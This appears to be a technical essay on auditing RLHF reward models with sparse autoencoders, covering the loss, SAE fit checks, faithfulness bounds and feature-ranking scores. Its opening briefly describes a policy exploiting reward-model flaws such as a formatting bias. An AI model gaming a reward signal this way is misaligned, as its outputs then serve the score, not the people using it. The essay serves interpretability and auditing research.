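# Auditing Reward Models with Sparse Autoencoder Features: Steering, Causal Attribution and Their Limits

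## Reward models, sparse autoencoders and what an audit has to show

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number scoring how good the answer is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm then adjusts the chatbot, called the policy, so that its answers score higher. The policy can pick up the reward model's mistakes. For example, if people tended to choose answers with headings and bullet points, the reward model may score this formatting higher whether or not it improves the answer, and the policy may learn to use it everywhere.

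An auditor of a reward model tries to find out what the model rewards. One way is to compare only the model's scores. Another is to examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from text to score. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much smaller network that splits those activations into a long list of features, some of which people can interpret. An auditor might hope to find a feature for Markdown formatting, such as bold type and headings, and work out how much of the score depends on it.

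### How a reward model is made

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the usual recipe. Developers start from a working language model and take off its last component, the unembedding, a matrix that turns the final activation vector into one number for every entry in the vocabulary. In its place they put a single linear layer with one output:

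r = w_r · h + b

Here h is the activation vector at the last token of the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one), w_r is a weight vector with the same number of entries, and b is a constant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the standard form. Moving h along w_r, the reward direction, raises the score in proportion to the distance moved, while moving h at right angles to w_r leaves the score unchanged.

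The training data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Developers train the model on the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The quantity σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) is the model's predicted probability that a person would pick y⁺. If the chosen answer scores 5 and the rejected one 3, the difference is 2, the predicted probability is about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. Scores of −95 and −97 give the same difference, probability and loss, so training does not favour either pair of scores, and a single score does not show whether an answer is good or bad. Before training InstructGPT's policy, the developers shifted all scores by a constant so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

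The free constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, since both answers in a pair share a prompt and the constant cancels. Nothing in the loss therefore gives meaning to a comparison between a score on one prompt and a score on another. The size of a difference within a prompt does have a meaning, because it is the log odds of the preference: a difference of 2 stands for odds of about 7.4 to 1. The bias b cancels too, which leaves

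r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = w_r · (h⁺ − h⁻)

and this reward difference is the thing an audit has to explain.

Some reward models, which researchers often call judges, have no such layer and answer in text. In *RLBFF* (2025), for example, a model answers Yes or No when asked whether an answer satisfies a stated principle, and the reward is the log probability of Yes minus the log probability of No. The normalising term cancels, so the reward equals the difference between the two logits, the raw outputs of the unembedding. If u_Yes and u_No are the unembedding rows for the two words, the reward is (u_Yes − u_No) · h. The vector u_Yes − u_No takes the place of w_r, and most of the methods for scalar reward models still apply.

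They carry over only if the verdict is settled at the token where the auditor reads the logits. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined a judge that had to write out its reasoning before its verdict. Over 279 responses, the probability of the verdict word it went on to write never fell below 0.99998, so the reasoning had already settled the verdict. Reading the first token before the judge writes anything can also mislead. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that three Qwen3 judges did not open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When the researchers pooled such pairs and forced a reading anyway, swapping the order of the two answers flipped the result 89.7% of the time, so the reading mostly tracked which answer came first. Across 41 judges in *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), editing the activations could change the verdict at earlier layers than the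 first layer where it could be read. The logit difference at the output is therefore a sound target for an audit but a poor guide to which layers produce the verdict.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds two outputs to it, one from attention, which moves information between tokens, and one from an MLP, which processes each token separately. The final activation h is therefore the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the layers have added. A score that is linear in h splits into one term for each part of this sum. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for examining reward models, builds on this property. The two 8-billion-parameter reward models that Nadaf examined have 32 layers and a residual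 stream 4,096 numbers wide.

The single numbers in that vector seldom stand for anything a person would recognise. The usual explanation is superposition: the model has use for more concepts than it has dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions, and each number takes part in many. An SAE tries to pull the directions apart again. In the form that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use, it has an encoder and a decoder:

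z = f( W_enc (h − b_pre) )

ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder maps an activation h of length d to a vector z with M entries, where M is many times larger than d, and the function f sets most of those entries to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from what remains. Training pushes ĥ as close to h as it can, by minimising the squared distance between them. Written out, the rebuilt activation is

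ĥ = b_pre + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

where d_i is the i-th column of W_dec. Whatever the SAE fails to rebuild, h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error, and an audit that looks only at features misses anything the reward model keeps there.

An SAE has more entries than its input has dimensions, so without a limit on how many can be nonzero, it could copy its input and we would learn nothing from it. SAEs commonly impose this limit in one of three ways. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute activations, times a constant, to the loss, so every active feature raises the loss. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest entries and zeroes the rest. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) kept 64 out of 16,384. A JumpReLU SAE zeroes any entry below a threshold learned separately for each feature and leaves larger entries unchanged.

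In what follows, a feature is one of these M units. It has an activation z_i, which varies from token to token, and a fixed decoder direction d_i, which it adds to the rebuilt activation in proportion to z_i. A name such as "the Markdown feature" is an auditor's guess from the texts on which the unit is active. The word "feature" also has a looser use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that interpretability researchers typically apply it to any meaningful piece of information they can extract from activations, without committing to an underlying factor that generated the data. An auditor therefore needs evidence to establish whether a Markdown feature matches the presence of Markdown in a text.

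Steering a feature means changing its activation while the model runs, by adding to it, fixing it at some value or setting it to zero, which is called ablation. The remaining layers then compute the score from the altered residual stream.

### Where the approach came from

In 2023 Marks, Abdullah and colleagues described the earliest experiments in this line on the forum LessWrong. They were trying to extend *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) to RLHF. They used reinforcement learning to tune Pythia models, small open language models with 70 to 410 million parameters, and looked for traces of the reward inside the tuned policy. The experiments did not use a reward model of the kind described above. In one, the reward was the sum of human sentiment ratings from a word list, in which "happy" might count for 4 and "sad" for −3. Such a crude reward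 is useful because the right answer is known in advance.

They picked the layers whose weights had changed most during tuning and trained two SAEs of different sizes on each. They kept the features that appeared in both dictionaries, reasoning that these were more likely to belong to the model than to the SAE, and GPT-4 wrote a description of each. In a second experiment, a sentiment classifier supplied the reward and the texts were film reviews. For the tuned 70-million-parameter model, 21 of 50 descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 of 50 for the untuned model. The researchers concluded that the data could not show that the model had internalised the reward. They thought it very unlikely that 13 of 50 sampled features in an untuned model would concern opinions about films, and they suspected the test data, because when every text is a film review, a feature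 for negative sentiment in general will look like a feature for negative film reviews. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), much the same group later trained simple predictors on SAE outputs to estimate the feedback implicit in a tuned model's activations, and compared the estimates with the true feedback.

Work on actual reward models came next. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied SAEs to a 7-billion-parameter model with a scalar output, and tested features by ablating them and by writing new prompts. In 2025 Shi and colleagues used features to choose which preference pairs to relabel or discard, and Zhang and colleagues built an SAE into the reward model, so that the score is a weighted sum of features. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ablated formatting features in existing reward models. The more recent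 *BiasReducer* (2026) trains an SAE-like network on the difference between the activations for two answers, and ties chosen units to attributes such as length, sycophancy and confidence from the start.

### Five claims an audit might make

"This reward model rewards Markdown" sounds like a single finding. An auditor with a Markdown feature in hand could mean at least five things by it:

1. Activation claim: the Markdown feature is more active on chosen answers than on rejected ones.
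2. Contribution claim: the feature adds to the score arithmetically, because its activation times w_r · d_i is positive.
3. Steering claim: changing the feature's activation while the model runs changes the score.
4. Text claim: adding Markdown to an answer, or taking it out, changes the score.
5. Training claim: a policy trained on this reward comes to write more Markdown.

The list runs from claims that are easy to test to the claims people worry about. No claim implies the one below it, so testing a claim near the top is not enough to establish one near the bottom, although it is tempting to report the result that way.

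The activation claim relates a feature to people's choices, not to the reward model's score. Suppose annotators chose the more thorough answers, and thorough answers happened to have headings. The Markdown feature will then be more active on chosen answers even if its decoder direction is orthogonal to w_r and no later layer uses it. Shi and colleagues' method starts from activation differences of this sort. They accept that spurious patterns can also separate chosen from rejected answers, and they have GPT-4o remove features that look unrelated to safety. This is a sensible way to filter features by what they are about, but it doesn't show whether the reward model uses them.

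For the contribution claim, suppose the feature has activation 4 on the last token and w_r · d_i is 0.3, so it contributes 1.2 to the score. If the SAE sits at the very end of the model, with only the linear layer after it, ablating the feature lowers the score by exactly 1.2, and the contribution claim and the steering claim are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues designed their method so that this holds. But most SAEs sit at earlier layers, where later layers also read the feature and may write something into the residual stream that cancels the 1.2 or triples it. A feature can also affect the score without contributing to it directly. The model takes its score from the last token alone, so a feature that is active only on asterisks in the middle of an answer has no direct contribution, but attention can carry its influence to the end.

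Some evidence suggests that the gap is large. Nadaf ranked the attention and MLP blocks of two reward models by arithmetical contribution, and again by how much the score changed when a block's activations were replaced with those from the other answer. On average, the two rankings were not positively correlated in either model. The comparison used one preference pair per quality dimension and tested whole blocks rather than SAE features, so it suggests that features may show a similar gap but doesn't measure it.

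The effect of steering a feature may not predict the effect of editing the text, because a writer cannot set a single feature to zero. Deleting the asterisks and hash signs from an answer changes its tokens, and with them every feature that responded to those tokens, including ones for list structure, line breaks and length. Some of these may raise the score where the Markdown feature lowered it. The label may also be wrong. If "the Markdown feature" actually responds to product listings, which are full of bold type, then ablating it will change the score, but stripping the Markdown from a physics answer will not. Steering can also put the model in a state that no text would produce. In a broadly similar case from the 2024 study, some features active on film titles and famous names were identified as relevant to the reward, but the attempt to exploit them by changing prompts did not work.

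The direct way to establish the text claim is to score two versions of one answer. Sun and colleagues had a language model write answers in Markdown and then remove the markup without changing the words. They defined format bias as the gap between the two scores. Ideally, only the markup differs between versions. This is nearly true for bold type but less so for a table, which becomes a jumble of words that a reader would be right to mark down. The test doesn't need an SAE. An auditor may use a feature to choose which edit to try, but comparing the two scores is enough to show whether the edit matters.

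Even a solid text claim leaves the training claim open. When developers train a policy on a reward model they usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* the policy maximises the reward minus β times the log of the ratio between its own probability for the answer and the starting model's, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Leave out the paper's optional extra term for pretraining text, and the best possible policy under this objective satisfies a simple rule:

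new odds = old odds × e^(Δ/β)

The odds are for the Markdown version against its plain counterpart, and Δ is the reward difference between them. With Δ = 0.5, training multiplies the odds by about 148 if β = 0.1 and by about 1.6 if β = 1. The same audit result is therefore compatible with a policy that formats everything and with one that has hardly changed.

Real training also stops short of the optimum, and it learns only from answers that the policy produces. If the policy never writes a table, the reward model never scores one, so a preference for tables has no effect. Repairing the reward model doesn't guarantee a repaired policy either. A reward model that has stopped rewarding verbosity in a probe may still reward it when a policy is trained against that model, which Nadaf lists as an open question.

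## Getting a sparse autoencoder that fits the reward model

To look for a Markdown feature, an auditor first needs an SAE that works on the reward model's activations. The auditor can use an existing SAE trained on the base model, the general language model the reward model was built from, or train a new one on the reward model itself. Either way, the auditor has to pick a layer and a set of tokens, then check how closely the score matches the original when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation.

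### Borrowing an SAE

Using a published SAE takes much less compute than training one. Llama Scope, a public collection for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, contains 256 SAEs covering all 32 layers. The larger ones have 131,072 features, with about 1.1 billion weights in the encoder and decoder of each SAE. Gemma Scope is a similar collection for Google's Gemma models. Neuronpedia, a public website, has machine-written descriptions of many of these features. Sun and colleagues used Llama Scope on six reward models and Gemma Scope on a seventh. They concentrated on the Llama family partly because SAEs were already available for it. An auditor whose reward model was built from another base model may not find a published SAE that fits.

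But the reward model's activations differ from the base model's. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the six, started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama, so it is two rounds of training away from the model on which Llama Scope learned its features. If either round created a new direction, Llama Scope's dictionary may be unable to represent it.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses the mismatch as a source of information. The paper fine-tunes a small Gemma model on four tasks and runs each resulting model through the same frozen Gemma Scope SAEs, so any change in a feature's activation must come from the model. This would be a good way to study what reward training changed. However, a feature's old description may no longer hold, because a fixed encoder responds to any shift in the model's activations along its weights, including shifts unrelated to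 the texts used to name the feature.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a model can change before an SAE trained on the original stops working, although the change it studies is deleting weights. On the intact Gemma 3 1B, the official SAE left 1.1% of the variance in activations unexplained. This rose to 2.4% after Wanda, a careful pruning method, had removed half the weights. After cruder pruning by weight size, it was 7.7%, and the number of active features per token fell from 11.4 to 4.5. For Gemma 2, the SAE left 26.7% unexplained even on the intact model, so an auditor should always test an SAE on the model it was trained on before using it on another. These results are only mildly reassuring, because pruning is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, whereas reward training changes what the final activation is used for.

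### Measuring the fit

The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the mean activation and the sums run over tokens. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the mean would score 1. The other standard number is L0, the average count of features active on a token. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* gives 20 to 100 as a good range. The two belong together, since an SAE can usually buy a lower FVU by switching on more features.

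FVU counts an error in every direction equally, and the reward doesn't. At the last layer only the error along the reward direction w_r matters. An SAE there could explain 99% of the variance and lose the whole preference in the remaining 1%, or explain 70% and lose none of it. An auditor therefore has to run the model. Sun and colleagues replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, let the later layers finish the computation, and record

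reward shift = | r(h) − r(ĥ) |

where r(h) is the original score and r(ĥ) the score after replacement. This is the right kind of test, but it looks at one answer at a time instead of at the reward difference. Take again a pair that scores 5 and 3. If reconstruction changes the scores to 5.9 and 3.9, both have shifted by 0.9 and the preference is untouched. If it changes them to 4.1 and 3.9, both have again shifted by 0.9, but the reward difference has dropped from 2 to 0.2 and the predicted probability of the chosen answer from 0.88 to 0.55.

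It is better to measure the difference directly. Write D for the original reward difference of a pair and D̂ for the difference after reconstruction. Over many pairs, the counterpart of FVU is

U_D = Σ (D̂ − D)² / Σ D²

which is 0 when every reward difference survives and 1 when reconstruction gives both answers in every pair the same score.

Even a close fit doesn't show that an SAE's features are useful for a particular task. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs from base models with SAEs from fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models' SAEs had much lower L0 and lower reconstruction error on average, but the base models' SAEs were far better at the task, which was detecting machine-written text. Poor fit is therefore a reason to reject an SAE, but any that fit well still need further testing.

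### What reconstruction does to real rewards

Sun and colleagues ran the Llama Scope SAEs on Skywork-Reward with real user queries from the WildChat dataset. In layers 0 to 9, the mean squared error stayed between 0.00006 and 0.004, with 34 to 50 active features, but the reward still shifted by 0.65 to 1.14. A change of 0.65 in the reward difference between two answers multiplies the odds of preference by 1.9, and a change of 1.14 multiplies them by 3.1. If the shift is the same for both answers, it cancels out, but the published figures don't show whether it is. An auditor looking for a Markdown bonus of half a point should check, because the shift is larger than the bonus.

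After layer 9, reconstruction error rose by orders of magnitude, and the reward shift and the number of active features became erratic. Sun and colleagues think this is because later layers hold patterns specific to the reward model, which the SAEs were not exposed to when trained on the base model. But when they ran the same SAEs on the base model, they reported that error and L0 closely matched the values on the reward model. If that match holds in the late layers, fine-tuning can't be the main reason for the deterioration. Some of the rise in error may be an artefact of the measure, because raw squared error grows with the size of the activations, which tend to get larger with depth. FVU would correct for that, but the artefact wouldn't explain the erratic reward shift.

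The 2024 preference-model study removes the mismatch by training its SAEs on the preference model itself. It trained six, at layers 2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20, each with about 32,000 features and 125 million tokens of web text and preference data. The SAEs at later layers still had worse metrics and less readable features. The study speculates that late activations, particularly in a reward model, may not be sparse sums of features, which would explain why training on the right model didn't help.

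The layer-20 SAE in that study had high FVU but also high cosine similarity, which measures how closely h and ĥ point in the same direction. This can happen when all activations share a large common component. Suppose two answers have activations (100, 1) and (100, −1), and the SAE returns (100, 0) for both. The cosine similarity is above 0.9999, but the SAE has captured nothing that distinguishes the answers. If w_r is (0, 1), the reward difference falls from 2 to 0. Cosine similarity is therefore close to useless for checking whether an SAE preserves reward differences.

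All this matters most if late layers determine a reward model's preference. An SAE at layer 5 can show that the model represents asterisks, but it is poorly suited to finding what the model computes later, such as whether a proof is correct. Sun and colleagues searched only layers 0 to 9 and found formatting features mainly in layers 1 to 3. This fits the idea that formatting is a surface cue, but the search couldn't have revealed anything about formatting in layer 25. Preference may also form earlier. In *Alignment is Localized* (2025), a regression over 16 layers gave weight only to layer 8, although its "reward" was a change in a language model's log probability, measured on one pair of models and a small dataset.

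### Training an SAE on the reward model

Shi and colleagues trained their own TopK SAEs on reward models made from Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The SAEs had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, and were trained on the residual stream three quarters of the way through the model (layer 12 of 16 in the smaller one). The first stage of training used activations from every token in 100 million tokens of general web text. The second stage continued training on safety preference data, using activations from only the last token of each sentence. Both stages used activations from the reward model, even for the web text.

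In the second stage, the choice of training tokens is a compromise between quantity and relevance to the score. Training on every token gives plenty of data, but most of it comes from the middle of sentences, where the reward model's activations may not yet hold much information about the answer's quality. The last token of the answer, which sets the score, would be ideal, but about 102,000 preference pairs supply only 204,000 such tokens. Sentence endings are more plentiful, and Shi and colleagues argue that they aggregate context needed for safety judgements. Sun and colleagues instead averaged features over ordinary tokens and excluded special tokens, such as the end-of-text marker, from both the search and the steering. If a reward model's score is computed at such a marker, this leaves the most important position unexamined.

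Shi and colleagues tested whether the second stage helped by using SAE features to pick preference pairs, flipping the labels of those pairs, and training a new reward model on the result. A larger drop in safety accuracy means the features were better at picking pairs that matter for safety. Flipping 0.5% of labels lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 83.1% with the two-stage SAE, and to 91.1% with an SAE trained only on general text. At 5% of labels the gap had nearly closed, at 71.8% against 73.8%. The evidence for using sentence endings rather than every token is weaker. When the researchers removed bad pairs instead of flipping labels, sentence endings did better on the smaller model by 1.1 points at a removal rate of 4%, and by 0.2 at 8%. Removing pairs at random gave between 91.2% and 93.0% depending on the rate, so a gap of one point could easily be noise.

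Their other comparisons don't settle much either. With 5% of labels flipped, an SAE at layer 4 lowered accuracy to 80.1%, one at layer 8 to 73.5% and one at layer 16, the last layer, to 63.4%, the best result by this measure. With 0.5% flipped, however, layer 12 lowered accuracy more than layer 16. Halving the dictionary to 8,192 features also lowered accuracy more than the chosen setting did at 5%. These comparisons test whether features are good for selecting data, so an SAE could do well on all of them and still distort the score badly.

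### Training for the score

Ordinary SAE training never looks at the reward. It might seem natural to add it, and language-model researchers have already done something similar. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes end-to-end SAEs, which put the reconstruction back into the model and minimise

loss = KL( ŷ, y )

where y is the model's original next-token distribution, ŷ is the distribution after reconstruction, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. This is expensive, because every training step runs the rest of the model. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the benefit is available at the end. He trained on reconstruction error as usual and added the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of the total. That closed 20% to 50% of the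 gap in prediction loss between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. Several other cheap corrections gave similar gains, and combining them gave little more, which suggests that they all repair the same mistake. On tests of what the features are good for, some results improved and others got worse.

A scalar reward has no next-token distribution, but the reward difference can take its place:

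loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (D̂ − D)²

with the first term averaged over the tokens of both answers and λ setting the weight of the second. The 2024 preference-model study proposed this combination of reconstruction and reward difference as future work. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) sounds like the same idea, but in its main method the reward serves only to select training texts, 1,000 with high reward and 1,000 with low, and never enters the loss.

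When an SAE is trained to preserve the score, a few last-layer features along w_r could preserve every reward difference perfectly. These features would only indicate whether the reward is high or low, which the auditor already knows from the score. So λ has to stay small enough that the SAE still reconstructs the rest of the activation. Another correction, adapting the model's weights to the SAE, is worse for an audit because the auditor would be examining a different reward model from the one in use.

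### A certificate for faithfulness

So far the checks have been averages on a sample. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a guarantee about the population from which the sample came. They ask whether a model that runs on SAE reconstructions, which they call the proxy, is close enough to the original to put a useful upper limit on the original's average prediction loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

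R ≤ R̂_proxy + ε̂ + W·η̂ + 2W √(ln(3/δ) / 2N) + W √(ln(6/δ) / 2N)

R is the original model's true average loss, and R̂_proxy is the proxy's measured loss on N held-out sequences. The reconstruction gap ε̂ is the average absolute change in loss that the SAE causes. The proxy may use only features that appeared on a separate calibration set, and η̂ is the share of held-out inputs that need any other feature. W is the width of the range of possible losses. The last two terms account for sampling error and shrink as N grows.

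The theorem assumes independent sequences, a model and SAE that nobody adjusts after seeing the test data, and a bounded loss. Next-token loss is unbounded, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix the model's prediction with a uniform guess. They call a certificate non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss of guessing uniformly over the vocabulary.

For Llama-3-8B at layer 30, with N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the terms sum to about 7.92 bits (6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748). Uniform guessing gives 16.97 bits, so the SAE passes comfortably. But the threshold is easy to pass, and at this same layer the unrestricted proxy agrees with the original model's top next token only 67% of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that the certificate concerns overall predictive behaviour and does not show that any feature is meaningful or causal.

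Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 of this model never pass, however large the sample. Early layers fail here and late ones do well, the reverse of what Sun and colleagues found. The two teams used different SAEs, models and measures. Errors made early also pass through more layers, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal show that they grow as they do. I think their setup is partly responsible too, because they kept 64 features active in a Llama SAE built for 192. At layer 30, a stricter form of the certificate needed about 774,000 samples with 16 active features, about 5,000 with 64, and about 1,000 with 128. In GPT-2 Small, depth made little difference. Neither study supports a general rule about which layers are safe.

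The theorem does not directly cover a scalar reward. Nadaf notes that tools built around next-token output need rederiving for a reward model's single linear output. Here the rederivation is fairly simple, because the proof uses little beyond a bounded loss and independent samples. A reward model's output on a preference pair can be treated as a prediction over a vocabulary of two, with probabilities σ(D) and 1 − σ(D). With the same half-and-half smoothing, W becomes log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, and a 50/50 prediction has a loss of 1 bit. With 2,000 pairs, the two sampling terms add 0.16 bits, so the bound can still be informative. The pairs would have to be independent, so one per prompt, and the guarantee would cover only answers like those in the sample. A policy in training soon produces different ones. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal fed their proxies random tokens, the certificates for all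 three models became vacuous.

But an auditor hardly needs a bound on the reward model's own loss. The question is whether the proxy prefers the same answer, and a simpler bound deals with that. If reconstruction reverses a fraction p̂ of N independent held-out preferences, the true rate is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

p̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2N )

With N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.027.

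### A go or no-go test

Suppose an auditor suspects that Markdown raises the reward by about half a point, and must choose between two borrowed SAEs, one at layer 8 and one at layer 24. The auditor collects 2,000 held-out preference pairs and 200 answers, each in matched Markdown and plain versions, and sets the limits before running any tests. Choosing the limits takes judgement, and the numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

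| Measurement | Limit | Layer 8 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVU | none | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Active features per token | 20 to 100 | 45 | 60 |
| U_D over 2,000 pairs | at most 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Preferences reversed | – | 70 (3.5%) | 350 (17.5%) |
| Upper bound on reversals | at most 10% | 6.2% | 20.2% |
| Markdown bonus, originally 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.10 |

The layer-24 SAE is clearly unsuitable, despite its better FVU. Reconstruction alone removes four fifths of the Markdown bonus, so ablating a feature could hardly show where the bonus came from. The auditor can train an SAE on the reward model at that layer and repeat the test, or stop using layer 24. The layer-8 SAE is suitable for questions about Markdown. To use it for sycophancy, the auditor would need matched pairs for that trait and would have to repeat the test in the last row.

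A sparse autoencoder that passes still distorts the reward model's scores somewhat. Here, reconstruction alone lowered the bonus from 0.50 to 0.42. If the auditor then ablates a Markdown feature at layer 8 and the bonus falls to 0.12, the ablation has removed 0.30, not the 0.38 found by comparing with the original bonus. The auditor can avoid this problem by adding the reconstruction error h − ĥ back after the edit, so that a run with no feature changed gives exactly the original score. The error itself remains unexamined.

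## Finding features that separate preferred from rejected answers

An SAE that preserves the reward difference can still have too many features for an auditor to read example texts for each one. Shi and colleagues had 16,384 features, and Sun and colleagues had about 1.3 million across ten layers. Both teams therefore gave every feature a candidate score, a statistic that is high when the feature behaves differently on two sets of answers, and closely examined only the highest-scoring features.

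Both teams' scores compare feature activations on two sets of texts and do not include the reward. A high score therefore supports the activation claim but none of the claims below it on the list of five. Correlating activations with the reward would not be enough to support those claims either. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that correlations, differences in class means and rank tests do not in general determine what an intervention on a feature will do. An auditor can use the scores to shortlist features for testing.

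### Two ways to rank features

Shi and colleagues run the reward model on each prompt with its chosen answer, and again with its rejected answer. They record every feature's activation at the last token of each sentence and add these up over the whole dataset, which gives each feature a chosen total H⁺ and a rejected total H⁻. The candidate score is

s = (H⁺ − H⁻) / (H⁺ + H⁻ + C)

where C is the mean of H⁺ + H⁻ over all features. Without C, a feature that fired once in the entire dataset, on a chosen answer, would get the maximum score of 1. With a very large C, the denominator would be nearly the same for every feature and the ranking would follow the raw difference H⁺ − H⁻. The mean is a compromise between the two.

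Both totals include the prompt. The model processes text from left to right, so a feature has the same activations on the prompt whichever answer follows. These prompt activations cancel in the numerator but enlarge the denominator, which lowers the score of a feature that is active on dangerous requests as well as on refusals.

Sun and colleagues start from their matched Markdown and plain answers. They average each feature's activation over the ordinary tokens of each version and subtract, which gives one difference per pair. If μ is the mean of a feature's differences and σ their standard deviation, the candidate score is in essence

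score = μ / σ

A feature can be scored by dividing the mean difference in its activation between preferred and rejected answers by the standard deviation of that difference across pairs. For the same mean difference, the score is larger in magnitude when the difference is more consistent. Multiplying the score by the square root of the number of pairs gives the t-statistic of a paired t-test.

The two formulas can disagree on the same data. The example below uses invented activations for four pairs, with one number per feature for each answer, and C works out to 20.

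| Feature | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Differences | s | μ/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 18, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 18, 0, 0, 0 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Lists | 6, 7, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 4, 3 | 2, 2, 1, 3 | 0.13 | 2.83 |
| Footnotes | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

For the tables feature, s is 18 / (18 + 20) ≈ 0.47. For the lists feature, it is (24 − 16) / (40 + 20) ≈ 0.13, because that feature is also quite active on rejected answers. The first formula therefore ranks tables first, while the second ranks lists far ahead. The second also gives tables and footnotes the same score, because a feature that fires in only one pair out of four gets 0.58 however strongly it fires.

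The better ranking depends on what the auditor is looking for. A safety dataset covers many kinds of harm, and a feature for refusing to reveal credit card numbers should be inactive on most pairs, so requiring consistency would exclude it. In a set of pairs made to differ in Markdown, every pair contains the change, so consistency is a reasonable requirement. Even there, the μ/σ score will tend to miss a table feature if few of the answers have tables.

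Sun and colleagues' actual formula has an extra step that is worth checking before reuse. They first rescale μ and σ to run from 0 to 1 across all features, then add a small constant ε to the rescaled σ to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose the raw means run from −1 to 3. A feature that is almost never active has a mean near 0, which becomes 0.25 after rescaling, and a spread near 0. With ε = 0.001, it scores about 250, while the feature with the largest mean, at a rescaled spread of 0.1, scores about 10. They keep only features with a positive mean, but this doesn't remove a nearly dead feature whose mean is slightly above zero. Their shortlisted features do respond to bold markers, headings and code blocks, so something evidently kept the dead ones out, but the choice of ε can decide the ranking with this formula.

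They kept the top ten features from 500 pairs and tested how much the list depended on the number of pairs. Using 50 pairs produced only three of the same ten features, 100 pairs produced six, and 1,000 pairs produced nine. A second set of 500 Markdown and plain pairs, taken from a public benchmark instead of written for the purpose, produced seven.

### What matching removes

Most preference data consist of natural pairs, in which two answers to a prompt differ in many ways at once. Take again the annotators who choose thorough answers, which also tend to have headings, and suppose a feature responds only to thoroughness. For one pair, the difference in the feature's activation is roughly

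d = a × (difference in formatting) + b × (difference in thoroughness) + noise

with a = 0 and b = 2. If chosen answers are more thorough by 0.5 on average, the mean of d is 1. An auditor who sorts the answers by headings will find the feature more active on those with headings, and may well call it a heading feature. Collecting ten thousand more pairs averages out the noise and makes the misleading result more precise. In a matched pair the difference in thoroughness is zero, so the mean of d depends only on a, and this feature drops out of the shortlist.

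This works only to the extent that the two versions in each pair match in everything but formatting. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 1,000 pairs across code, mathematics, reasoning and chat, filtered out near-duplicate prompts and leftover markup, audited 50 pairs by hand and kept 500. In their printed example, about planning a birthday party, the plain version is missing the words "Planning Tips" as well as the heading marks around them. A feature for titles would respond to this difference in wording. A script that strips the markup from one version and compares the remaining words with the other would catch the mismatch.

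The plain and Markdown versions of an answer also differ in token count. If the plain version has 100 tokens and the Markdown version has 120, a content feature with a total activation of 10 in both averages 0.100 per token in the plain version and 0.083 in the Markdown version. This error is harmless here because it pushes content features towards a negative mean difference, and the method keeps only features with a positive one. It would matter to an auditor looking for features that Markdown suppresses.

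The larger limitation is that many traits can't be isolated in a pair of answers that are otherwise the same. Sun and colleagues also built pairs that differ only in politeness, but correcting a wrong proof or turning a refusal into compliance changes the content too. For questions about safety or reasoning, an auditor therefore has to use natural pairs, or something close to them, and check for confounds directly.

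### Using the shortlist to select training data

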